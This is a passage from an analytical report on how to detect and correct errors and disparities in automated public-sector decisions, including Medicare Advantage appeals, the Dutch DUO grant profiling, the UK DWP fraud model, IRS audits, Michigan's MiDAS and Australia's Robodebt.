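Medicare is the US public health insurance for older people and some disabled people. More than half of its members are in Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. For many treatments, these insurers require *prior authorisation*, which means they must approve the treatment before they will pay for it. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that the insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million requests that year. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5% of the refusals, and the insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed.

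That makes about 380,000 reversals, or 9% of all refusals. If a reversal means that the refusal was wrong, the limits are 9% and 98%, nearly as far apart as in the invented example. But KFF points out that the first request may have lacked the documents needed to justify the treatment, in which case the insurer could have been right to refuse it given the information it had.

The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) examined three kinds of post-hospital care. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* covers skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) presents those results alongside the inspector general's figures for rehabilitation facilities and long-term care hospitals. The last two columns of the table apply the formulas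 above.

| Type of care | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals won | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% | 82% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% | 77% |

Appeals confirmed errors in 17% of nursing refusals and 13% of long-term care hospital refusals. These shares are close, even though 95% of the nursing appeals succeeded and only 36% of the hospital appeals did, because patients refused a long-term care hospital appealed twice as often. The inspector general was right to worry about the nursing refusals that nobody challenged. When almost every appeal succeeds, it is hard to believe that the unchallenged refusals were nearly all sound, though this cannot be disproved from the figures. The first refusal also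 delayed care after hospital by five to six days on average.

The insurer that refused the request decides the first appeal, so these reviewers are no more independent than the British department's, yet they reverse a far larger share of decisions. One possible reason is that when a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and a defeat there lowers the plan's official quality rating. Upheld refusals do not go automatically to an outside medical reviewer in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, or in the marketplaces where people buy their own insurance. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that the largest insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage in 2025, compared with 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the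 marketplaces.

This is suggestive evidence that an independent reviewer can improve the internal review that comes before it. But the three markets serve different patients, and UnitedHealth reversed 81% of appealed refusals in Medicaid without the threat of automatic review. An insurer may also overturn its own refusal to protect its rating, whatever it thinks of the case. In Britain, claimants have to start the independent appeal themselves and most do not, so the department can usually expect that nobody outside will review a decision it upholds.

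Insurers use artificial intelligence to review some requests, and KFF thinks technology partly explains why the typical response now takes about a day. But the published data do not separate refusals that involved software from the rest. The 2025 data are worse than the older series in one respect, because insurers only have to publish percentages. An insurer that reports reversing 0% of appealed refusals may have rejected every appeal or received none. Without the number of appeals, nobody can calculate the limits.

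### Mashaw's case for management

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court gave welfare recipients the right to a hearing before the authorities stopped their benefits. In 1974 the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw published an article on what he called the "management side of due process". The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, summarises his argument that fair hearings are not enough to make decisions accurate, so agencies also need quality assurance. The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* (2022) recounts that his work had already led an advisory body to recommend in 1973 that federal agencies adopt "statistical quality assurance reporting systems".

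Ho and colleagues give three reasons why appeals fall short. The right to appeal is of little use to people who lack the resources to exercise it. Appealed cases also give a misleading picture of the rest, because factors unrelated to the quality of a decision affect who appeals. For example, whether the US authorities detain an immigrant affects the chance of an appeal, however flawed the order. Finally, a tribunal that corrects one case may never find out what caused the error, while a manager who samples decisions can trace a pattern of mistakes to a confusing form or a badly trained team.

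Hearings were rare in American social insurance long before Mashaw wrote. Burton reports in *The Appeals System in Old-Age and Survivors Insurance* that officials setting up the appeals system in 1940 expected between 5,000 and 20,000 requests a year. They received slightly under 1,000 a year on average, and requests never exceeded 0.2% of claims. Old-age pension claims depend largely on age and past earnings, so there may have been few mistakes to contest. The low number could equally mean that many people accepted wrong decisions.

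*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) draws a similar contrast between two ways the US Congress can supervise agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for problems itself by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups watch the agencies and report what they find. Patrols are expensive, and much of the time goes to checking places where nothing is wrong. Alarms cost Congress less and direct its attention to people who are unhappy, so a legislature that seems to be neglecting its duty may be supervising sensibly.

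In public administration, a random control sample can find errors that nobody has reported, while an appeal depends on someone affected coming forward. Appeals work well when the people harmed can see the harm and are organised enough to report it. A trade association facing a new regulation is much more likely to meet these conditions than a visa applicant in a slow queue. An authority that relied on appeals alone could not tell a system without errors from one whose victims had not noticed them.

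Appellants supply facts that no sample of files contains. In 2019 DWP staff began contacting PIP claimants during reconsideration to collect more evidence, and the share of reconsiderations that changed the award rose from 23% in January to 39% in December. There was no comparison group, so something else may have contributed, and the share has since fallen to 26%. But such a large rise suggests that many of the original files lacked important evidence. A reviewer who sampled those files without speaking to anyone would have passed many of the decisions as correct.

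An appellant can also challenge the rule itself, as people did before Australian tribunals over the income-averaging method behind the Robodebt scheme. Quality reviewers normally check only whether staff applied the authority's rules. Sampling does not guarantee better decisions either. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) found that random review at the veterans' appeals board had no appreciable effect.

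An authority can combine the two methods by sampling the people who did not appeal and asking them for the evidence an appellant would have brought. In the example of 10,000 refusals, suppose the office randomly samples 400 of the 9,500 claimants who did not appeal and finds that 40 were wrongly refused. That is 10%, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Adding the 300 successful appeals puts the overall error rate between roughly 10% and 15%. Based on the appeals alone, it could have been anywhere from 3% to 98%. Some of the 400 would not reply, and the office should count them as unknown instead of assuming that they had no complaint.

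### Finding out how the UK marriage tool worked

The Home Office uses a triage tool to decide which couples planning to marry or form a civil partnership to investigate for a possible sham relationship. A couple flagged by the tool may receive a letter about the investigation, but nothing tells them that software was involved, so they can hardly challenge the flag. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, tried to find out how the tool worked, and the Legal Action Group, which publishes on access to justice, describes how long this took.

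The charity made several freedom of information requests between 2020 and 2022 and obtained the Home Office's equality impact assessment, which showed that the tool used eight criteria. The department had blacked out all but the couple's age difference and whether they had travelled together. The assessment also seemed to show that staff did not check every red case before an investigation began.

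The charity asked for more information in February 2021, then requested an internal review of the response and waited nearly eight months for the result. It learned that the tool was a *random forest*, a machine-learning method that combines the results of many decision trees, and that bias in the past cases used to train it was a continuing concern. The last response came in October 2022.

Early in 2023 the charity sent the Home Office a formal letter before possible legal action. It then learned that the tool used six criteria instead of eight, but was not told when or why the criteria had changed, or whether the two it knew about were still in use. The department also said that since "at least the end of 2021" staff had manually reviewed every red case before deciding whether to investigate. If so, one of the charity's most important findings had been out of date for over a year.

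The Home Office may have had a sound reason to hide some criteria, as the Department for Work and Pensions does for its advances model. But that does not explain why it took so long to disclose what type of model it used and whether a person checked the results. Canadian visa applicants trying to explain a refusal have run into similar gaps. An engaged couple with a wedding date does not have the lawyers, experience or several years that the Public Law Project had, and the department might replace the version of the tool that flagged them before they understood it.

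### Rights to contest an automated decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, is the best-known right of this kind. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that a law authorises. In the first two cases, the organisation must let the person get a human to intervene, give their own view, and contest the decision. Public bodies usually rely on the third exception, which requires the authorising law to contain suitable safeguards.

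A triage tool can fall outside Article 22 if the sorting does not count as a decision, if an official takes part in it, or if its effect is not significant enough. Public bodies often argue that their software only sorts and that a person decides.

The EU's Court of Justice weakened that argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a score for a woman, and the bank then refused her a loan. The agency said it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would owe the applicant an explanation, since the bank did not know how the agency had calculated the score and the agency had not refused the loan.

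The same reasoning could apply to a risk rating that officials nearly always follow. It would be harder to apply to the old UK visa tool, because officers at Croydon granted about half of the applications rated red. A claimant might do better to argue that the rating determined something else, such as whether the authority opened an investigation or how long the person waited. A court would then have to decide whether an investigation or a delay is significant enough. Stopping a benefit payment for two months probably would be, unlike an extra day's wait.

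De Bellis reports that Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, has gone further in public administration, building on Article 22 to require human input that can check, confirm or refute an automated decision. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, mainly to clarify when organisations may make fully automated decisions. The proposal would not create a separate right to contest a sorting step.

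The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 moved the UK away from the EU's approach by replacing the British version of Article 22 with rules that have been in force since February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions by purely automated means in most circumstances, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. They must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

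These safeguards apply only to decisions made without "meaningful human involvement". Merely approving whatever the software proposes does not count as meaningful, which should help people in offices where review has become a formality. But a real review by one official removes the statutory right to contest the decision, even if the software chose whom the official examined. The Home Office says the marriage tool has worked this way since at least the end of 2021. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement. British courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling but do not have to follow it.

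Rights to information are often weakest for people whom software has flagged as suspicious. French law lets people ask how far an algorithm contributed to a decision about them, which criteria it used and how it weighted them. De Bellis notes that the law makes exceptions for the prevention and investigation of offences, so a taxpayer whom an algorithm had flagged for suspected fraud could not obtain its source code. An honest taxpayer would have to show that the program was wrong without seeing how it worked.

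## Audits that compare groups

A *disparity audit* compares how often software flags people in different groups, or how often it flags them wrongly. The auditor needs a record of who was flagged but does not need access to the program, so the method is useful when an authority keeps its criteria secret.

Comparing groups can also reveal unequal burdens, which reviewers can seldom see in a single file. If software sends 10% of one group's claims for investigation and 5% of another's, each file may still contain a plausible reason for the check, such as a recent change of address.

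### Flagging rates and hit rates

Auditors can compare two groups, A and B, in two ways:

**flagging-rate ratio = share of group B flagged ÷ share of group A flagged**

**hit-rate ratio = hit rate in group B ÷ hit rate in group A**

A ratio of 1 means the groups are equal on that measure. An unequal flagging rate does not prove unfairness, because the problem the software looks for may be more common in one group. Authorities therefore often point to the hit rates, the share of flagged cases in which staff confirm a problem. If the hit rate is 30% in both groups, the software seems to flag both on equally good grounds.

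That inference is unsafe, as an invented example shows. Each group makes 10,000 claims, of which 500 are high-risk, 500 are borderline, and the other 9,000 are correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **High-risk claims** | 500, of which 30% contain a problem; all flagged | 500, of which 50% contain a problem; all flagged |
| **Borderline claims** | 500, of which 10% contain a problem; all passed | 500, of which 10% contain a problem; all flagged |
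| **Flagging rate** | 5% | 10% |
| **Problems confirmed** | 150 of 500 | 300 of 1,000 |
| **Hit rate** | 30% | 30% |

The office investigates borderline claims from group B and ignores equally risky ones from group A. The hit rates are still equal, because group B's high-risk claims are more likely to have problems than group A's, which raises its average. The office also investigates honest people in group B twice as often, about 7.2% of them compared with 3.6% in group A. Whenever hit rates are equal and problems are rare, the ratio between the two groups' investigation rates for honest people will be about the same as the ratio between their overall flagging rates.

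A high flagging rate for a group is better evidence of a fault when the group's hit rate is low, since many of its members then go through checks that find nothing. But hit rates also depend on the officials who confirm the problems. Officials who distrust a group may uphold more of its flags, which would make heavy flagging of that group look justified.

### The Dutch student grant

Students in the Netherlands get a larger grant if they live away from their parents. In 2024 a vocational student received €296.51 a month if living away from home and €90.85 if living at home, so some students have a reason to register at a false address. From 2012 to 2023, the Education Executive Agency (DUO) used a simple scoring rule to decide whose address to check. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* gives a history of the case, and *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm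 Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the rule.

The rule used age, distance from the parents' address and type of education. Younger students and those living closer to their parents got more points. DUO then multiplied the points by 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the higher vocational levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. A 19-year-old living between 5 and 10 kilometres from their parents got 65 points for age and distance. With those points, a student at the lowest vocational level scored 78, which was high risk, while a university student scored 52, which was medium.

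DUO staff chose whom to visit from the scored list, looking for students who lived with a relative or in a home with many residents for its size and leaving out those who lived alone or in student housing. Inspectors arrived unannounced and might ask to look in cupboards or see clothes and toiletries. DUO only had to show that a student plausibly did not live at the registered address, not that they lived with their parents. The student then had to repay about €2,000 for each year and could face a fine of up to half the excess grant, or all of it for a repeat offence.

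The rule scored more than 350,000 students, but inspectors visited far fewer. They made 24,000 visits between 2012 and 2022, and journalists reported that DUO had accused almost 10,000 students of fraud over a decade. In June 2023 the same journalists published figures from 32 lawyers who had represented students against DUO. Of their 376 clients, 367 (97.6%) had a migration background. People who hire lawyers are not a random sample, so these figures could not measure the disparity, but the share was high enough to need an explanation. The education minister stopped the scoring, ordered DUO to select students at random and commissioned outside research.

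DUO had no record of students' ethnicity, so it asked the national statistics office, Statistics Netherlands, for figures on groups of students. The office has records of where people and their parents were born, and counts people as having a non-European migration background if they or at least one parent were born outside Europe. In 2014 such students made up 22% of those receiving the larger grant but 36% of those rated high or very high risk. They were twice as likely as students with a Dutch background to get such a rating.

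Education level explains much of this. Students with a non-European background made up 63% of grant recipients at the lowest vocational levels and 13% of those at university. They also tended to live closer to their parents. They were older on average, which lowered their scores, but not enough to offset the other two effects.

The manual selection made the disparity worse. Among students whom the rule rated high risk in 2014, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to get a visit as those with a Dutch background. In 2019 the ratio was 3.6. An audit of the scores alone would have missed this. The finding is further evidence that human selection after the sorting does not necessarily correct a bias.

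Under European law, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. DUO's best defence is that staff found misuse in 38.9% of the cases selected in 2014, compared with under 4% in a random sample. Random selection would have needed about ten times as many intrusive visits to find the same number of false claims.

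However, the 38.9% probably includes students whom DUO wrongly accused under its low standard of proof. The figure also does not show that all three characteristics were necessary. The designers chose them at a workshop and by looking for patterns in the data, and outside researchers found no documents that justified the weights. Dropping education might have reduced accuracy only slightly, though distance would still have put students with a non-European background at a disadvantage.

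In March 2024 the government accepted that the selection method had discriminated indirectly, and apologised. In November the minister announced that DUO would reverse the decisions based on the method and compensate the students, under a plan whose cost Holstege and colleagues put at €61 million. That month the Dutch data protection authority went further than the government, concluding that treating students differently by education, distance and age without an objective justification was direct discrimination.

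### Why nobody noticed for a decade

Officials checked the rule for discrimination by looking at its inputs, not its results. In 2017 a scandal over childcare benefits, in which the tax authorities had used non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor, led the education ministry to ask whether DUO did anything similar. The ministry concluded that there could be no discrimination because the criteria were "objective" and did not include race. A request from parliament in 2021 led to much the same answer.

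The consultancy PwC later counted four clear warning signs between 2010 and 2023 that DUO did not handle carefully enough. In 2020 DUO accidentally sent a student an email that showed the addresses of 28 others. The student noticed that nearly all of them had non-Dutch surnames, which amounted to a crude disparity audit. The student's lawyer raised possible bias with DUO, which replied that its criteria were objective. The lawyer then raised it with a court, which did not investigate the rule.

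Appeals did not expose the pattern either. More than 6,000 students objected to DUO's decisions, and about a fifth succeeded. Students also won a quarter of almost 1,500 court cases. Most of the lawyers Amnesty International interviewed had not known that DUO used a risk profile. From 2022, DUO's standard letter mentioned the profile but not type of education.

DUO evaluated its enforcement every year until 2017, but these evaluations covered only costs and benefits. It also drew random samples in 2014 and 2017, which measured how common misuse was. Neither DUO nor the ministry examined how the selection affected different groups, although Statistics Netherlands could probably have supplied the figures at any time if asked.

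### Looking for groups without demographic records

Many authorities cannot easily get such figures. Data protection law in the EU restricts the use of data on ethnicity, religion and health, although the EU's AI Act may allow it where strictly necessary to detect bias. Holstege and colleagues therefore tested a method of looking for heavily flagged groups using only the data an authority already has. They applied it to 214,599 students whom DUO had scored in 2014.

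The method sorts people into clusters in four steps:

1. Put all the students in one cluster.
2. Find the cluster in which the ratings vary most, meaning the one closest to an even mix of high-risk and other students.
3. Split it into two clusters, keeping students with similar education, age and distance together, provided that neither is too small.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no acceptable split remains.

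A search like this will find differences even if the software flags people at random, because some clusters will have more flags by chance. The researchers therefore used 80% of the students to form the clusters and the other 20% to test them. A pattern that arises by chance in the 80% is unlikely to recur in the 20%.

They also applied a Bonferroni correction, which makes the test stricter as the number of clusters grows. With three clusters and the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, each result has to meet a threshold of about 1.7%. In simulations without any bias, the two safeguards together kept false alarms to the expected 5%. The correction also made the method less likely to detect real differences.

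| DUO's students in 2014 | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of students** | 56,354 | 123,203 | 35,042 |
| **Typical student** | At university, living far from parents | In higher professional education | In vocational education, living near parents |
| **Rated high risk** | 3% | 19% | 50% |
| **Non-European migration background (estimate)** | 10% | 17% | 41% |

The last row comes from the national statistics, not the clustering. Without it, an auditor would know that vocational students living near their parents received the most flags, but would have to guess or find out separately who those students were.

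This was also an easy test, because DUO's score depended almost entirely on the three characteristics used to form the clusters. The method largely recovered the scoring rule, which an auditor could have read directly. The method may be more useful for a complicated model with many inputs, but the Dutch data do not establish that.

The method can miss a disadvantaged group that is spread evenly across the clusters, or one smaller than the minimum cluster size, which was at least 5,000 here. It could not detect the bias that staff added when they chose whom to visit, because the researchers applied it to the scores. It also could not identify wrong flags, because DUO had established the truth for only 3,179 students. Holstege and colleagues present it as a starting point for experts, who must still decide whether a difference is unlawful.

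### Age and nationality in the UK advances model

In July 2025, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions published a disparity audit of its fraud model for benefit advances. It compared groups on how often the model rated their requests as high risk in 2024–25 and how often staff then refused payment. In the table, a ratio of 1 means the group's rate equals the comparison group's. The last column is the product of the two ratios, which roughly compares how many requests per thousand the model flagged and staff then refused.

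| Group | Compared with | Flagging-rate ratio | Hit-rate ratio | Flagged and refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 2.0 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.2 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.6 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.2 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.2 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.2 |

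The model flagged people over 65 about 49 times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but the over-65s made up only 0.1% of the data.

The department tests fairness by checking whether the two ratios point in the same direction. If the model flags a group more often and staff also uphold a larger share of those flags, the department takes this as a sign that the model is following the real pattern of fraud. The results for people aged 55 to 65 were a problem by this test because the model flagged them nearly three times as often, but its flags were much less likely to be right. The department decided to retrain the model but concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination, partly because a person makes every decision and the typical delay is short.

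Checking only whether each ratio is above or below 1 is too lenient. Couples pass because both their ratios are below 1, but the model flags them almost as often as single people, and those flags are correct about a quarter as often. People aged 55 to 65 have a higher relative hit rate than couples, yet the department regarded their result as a problem.

The nationality result is harder to judge. Staff upheld flags about equally often for UK and non-UK nationals, and the ratio of the two rates, 0.97, was not significantly different from 1. This gives the department's position some support. But flags can be upheld equally often even when the groups are treated unequally. Because fraud is rare, an honest non-UK national was probably about 2.3 times as likely to be checked as an honest UK national.

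The department adds that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a fraudulent request recorded under a foreign nationality may not come from a foreigner. This is a good reason not to treat the figures as evidence of any group's honesty, but it does not help honest claimants whose requests resemble the fraudulent ones.

As in the control sample, a flag counts as "correct" only because an employee refused to pay. If employees distrusted foreign claimants, that would therefore raise the group's hit rate.

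The department said it could test only one protected characteristic, age, because it could calculate age from the date of birth on the claim. It relies on an optional questionnaire for the others, and fewer than 70% of flagged claimants had answered it, so there are no results for sex, disability or ethnicity. The department does not count nationality as a protected characteristic, although section 9 of the Equality Act includes it in the definition of race.

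Campaigners have objected to the secrecy around the department's algorithms, and the Public Law Project doubts that such small savings make this one proportionate. That doubt also matters legally, because under the Equality Act an authority can defend a rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage only if the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The direct savings are a fairly weak justification for a large disparity, unless the model also deters a lot of fraud.

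The Independent Monitoring Authority, which oversees how UK public bodies treat EU citizens with rights under the Brexit agreements, looked into possible discrimination based on nationality. In *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), published on 6 August, it announced that it would take no further action. It was satisfied that nationality "is not a risk factor in the model", that safeguards were in place and that these EU citizens were not at increased risk of disadvantage.

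In 2017, the Dutch education ministry wrongly drew a similar conclusion from similar evidence. A model that does not use nationality can still flag foreign nationals more often through characteristics correlated with nationality. The IMA may have had better grounds than it could publish, since it saw classified data from the department. The published ratio of 2.27 covers all non-UK nationals, and EU citizens may fare better than the others. But outsiders cannot check either possibility, and the IMA's published decision does not explain how it interpreted the ratio.

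### Race and tax audits in the United States

In 2021, President Biden ordered federal agencies to assess how their programmes affected racial equity. Treasury economists then gave a Stanford University team access to anonymised tax returns, according to Stanford HAI (2023), the university's artificial intelligence institute. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied about 148 million returns for 2014 and 780,000 tax audits by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). US tax records do not include race, so the researchers had to infer it.

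The researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. Suppose that 12% of the population is Black, so the odds for any taxpayer start at 12 to 88. If the taxpayer's first name is three times as common among Black people as among others, the surname twice as common and the neighbourhood four times as common (invented figures), the odds rise 24-fold to 288 to 88, a probability of 77%. The method assumes that first name, surname and neighbourhood are unrelated to one another among people of the same race, which is only roughly true.

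The researchers used these probabilities in two ways:

- **The lower estimate** counts the taxpayer above as 77% of a Black taxpayer and 23% of a non-Black one. This blurs the groups together. It gives tax audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a ratio of 2.9.
- **The higher estimate** fits a straight line through the audit rates at different probabilities and compares its two ends. It probably exaggerates the gap, because names and neighbourhoods are also linked to income, which affects who is audited. It gives a ratio of 4.7.

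The true ratio should lie between the two estimates. To test this, the researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which list the race voters reported, and the errors ran in the expected directions. McCartan and Fisher (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, warn that estimates based on names and addresses generally understate disparities. They propose a correction that assumes surnames are unrelated to the outcome once race, location and other recorded characteristics are taken into account.

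The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity (2024) reports that later research by the Treasury and the IRS confirmed the disparity, though that research also relied on inferred race.

Most of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low- and middle-income workers. According to Fortune (2024), Black taxpayers made 21% of the claims but faced 43% of the audits of the credit. Software selected most of the audited returns automatically, without using race. When Elzayn and colleagues compared claimants who had underpaid similar amounts, Black claimants still had higher audit rates, so differences in underpayment don't fully explain the disparity.

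To avoid the selective labels problem, the researchers used nearly 72,000 returns from the agency's research programme, which draws a stratified random sample and checks each return almost line by line. They treated the credit claimants in the sample as the whole population and simulated different ways of choosing 1.45% of them, the actual audit rate for the credit.

| How the IRS chooses returns | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
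|---|---|---|
| Actual selection in 2014 (lower estimate) | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Most underpaid tax of any kind, if known in advance | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Most underpaid tax of any kind, as predicted by a model | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest overclaimed credits, if known in advance | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest overclaimed credits, as predicted by a model | 2.84% | 1.09% |

The direction of the disparity depends on what the software looks for. Claimants who underpay the most tax tend to be business owners who hide enough income to seem eligible for the credit, and they are disproportionately not Black. Overclaimed credits more often involve a child the taxpayer was not entitled to claim. The researchers estimated that 27% of Black claimants and 16% of others had made such an error. They suggest that lower marriage rates contribute, because someone who helps raise an unmarried partner's child generally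 cannot claim that child.

The IRS's main programme for auditing the credit looked for overclaimed credits. Comparing hit rates would not have exposed the effect of this choice, because a flag would have counted as correct whenever the examiner found an overclaimed credit.

Prediction errors made the gap larger. Perfect targeting of overclaimed credits would have produced a gap of 1.1 percentage points, compared with the actual 2.0. One possible reason is that the birth certificates of children claimed by Black taxpayers were more likely to lack the father's details, which the IRS uses to check who may claim a child. The agency's formula is confidential, so the researchers based their account of the causes partly on their own imitation of it.

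A practical argument for the agency's approach is that auditing a typical claim for the credit cost about $23, compared with about $370 if the claimant had substantial business income. Pursuing all underpaid tax would therefore mean fewer audits, at least at first, but the researchers estimated that the extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost.

In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, wrote to the Senate that he was "deeply concerned" by the findings and that the agency did not consider race when selecting returns. In September the IRS (2023) reported that internal research had validated the general findings. It had already changed how its risk scores used information about where children live. It also promised substantially fewer postal audits of the credit and similar benefits. In May 2024 Fortune quoted Werfel as saying the agency had moved to "dramatically reduce" these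 audits.

Auditing fewer claims for the credit should narrow the overall racial gap, since most of the gap came from those audits, but it may not change the ratio of Black to other claimants among those still audited. In the September letter, the IRS did not commit to targeting all underpaid tax, the change that reversed the disparity in the simulations, but it promised to test two other ways of selecting returns and publish the results.

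## From a finding to a correction

After researchers found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often than others, the agency changed how it scored later tax returns. Such a change doesn't help people already affected by the old scores. After a finding, an authority can correct the case in which the error was found, find and correct every other case with the same error, and change or stop the system to prevent further errors. An authority that takes one of these steps may never take the others.

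### Who can act, and with what records

| Step | Who can usually order it | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct the case found** | The authority, a tribunal or a court | The file and the reasons for the decision |
| **Correct everyone else affected** | The authority, or a court if many people sue together | For each case, the version of the software, the data it used and the result |
| **Change or stop the system** | The head of the authority or a minister; a court can declare a practice unlawful | The rules in each version, and when and why they changed |

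A tribunal can normally decide only the appeal before it. It can cancel one person's debt, but the office can still send the same demand to someone else. Ombudsmen can examine the whole system but can usually only recommend a change. The second and third steps therefore depend mostly on the authority that made the mistake, which also has to pay for them.

Suppose a software update on 1 March made a benefits office read monthly income as weekly income, and another update fixed the fault three weeks later. If the office recorded the software version and input data for each case, it can list everyone affected, repeat the calculation correctly and contact those whose result changes. If it kept only the results, it has to open every file from that period. It cannot simply run the old cases through today's system, because the rules and the data may have changed since.

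### The cost of delay

A faulty system affects more people every week that it runs:

**people affected = cases per week × share wrong × weeks until the system changes**

At 1,000 cases a week and a 3% error rate, the system gets 30 cases wrong a week, or 1,560 a year. If 5% of the people affected appeal and all of them win, the tribunal corrects 78 cases and the other 1,482 stay wrong. Stopping the system four weeks earlier would spare 120 people a wrong decision, more than a year of successful appeals would help.

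The delay includes the time it takes to notice the fault, accept that it is one, and change the system, and better checks shorten only the first of these.

Stopping a system also means that staff have to do its work by hand, which delays decisions. As with review before decisions take effect, the delay hurts people who are due an approval much more than people who face a penalty. An authority should therefore need less proof of a fault to pause penalties than to pause approvals.

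### Michigan's unemployment fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for fraud in benefit claims. Many employers reported wages by the quarter, while people claimed benefits by the week. In many cases the agency spread the wages evenly over the quarter. Someone who worked in January and February, lost the job and claimed benefits in March would appear to have worked while claiming. Government Technology reports that the system also went through old cases, some from as far back as 2007.

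The software sent some of these cases to an investigator and decided the rest itself. In August 2015, the agency ended the fully automated decisions and required trained staff to make any finding of fraud. This change left the existing findings in place.

Sander Levin, a member of Congress from Michigan, pressed the state to re-examine the cases. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the first result, that the system had been wrong 93% of the time. This figure became well known, but according to the Associated Press (2017), it covered only the 22,427 cases the agency had reviewed, out of about 53,600.

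The agency then re-examined every case from October 2013 to August 2015 in which someone received a fraud penalty and did not appeal. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports the results, and MIRS News Service gives the total number of reversals as 43,928.

| Who made the original finding | Cases re-examined | Findings reversed |
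|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| **All** | **62,784** | **70%** |

The 85% figure is a better estimate than the 93% because it covers all the unappealed findings that software made alone. That is about 350 reversed findings a week while the system ran without staff. Appeals had resolved only 4,955 other cases, about 7% of the total, so a review limited to appeals would have missed most of the errors.

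The lower rate for investigators may mean that they caught some mistakes, or that the cases sent to them were stronger. Either way, investigators had handled almost 10,000 findings that the agency later reversed.

A reversal did not always mean that the person had been entitled to the money. The agency said in August 2017 that most of these people had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. Three months earlier, in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), it had given a different main reason: 72% of the 6,872 reversals up to then involved wages averaged over a quarter, a practice the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and many employers did not, so some of these people may have worked while claiming. But a quarterly average does not show what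 someone earned in a particular week, so it is not sufficient evidence for an accusation of fraud.

By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. Someone penalised at the start had by then waited almost four years. InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system* reports that a lawsuit the attorney Jennifer Lord filed in 2015 was still in the courts years later. Lord feared that some people whose claims went back a decade would have no remedy.

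### Robodebt: rulings that stayed in one case

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to Level 27 Chambers' *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*. A computer compared people's income in tax records with the income they had reported to Centrelink, the welfare service. If the two differed, the system asked the person to explain the difference online. If the person supplied nothing further, the system calculated an average fortnightly income from the tax data and used it to raise a debt. The Mandarin's *Robodebt failures 'should have been obvious' to senior public servants, judge finds* quotes a judge describing this last step.

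The method failed for anyone with an irregular income. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while on benefits for the other half. Her average over the year is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would calculate that she had A$1,000 of unreported income in every fortnight on benefits. She would have to find old payslips to clear herself, although the law required the government to prove the debt.

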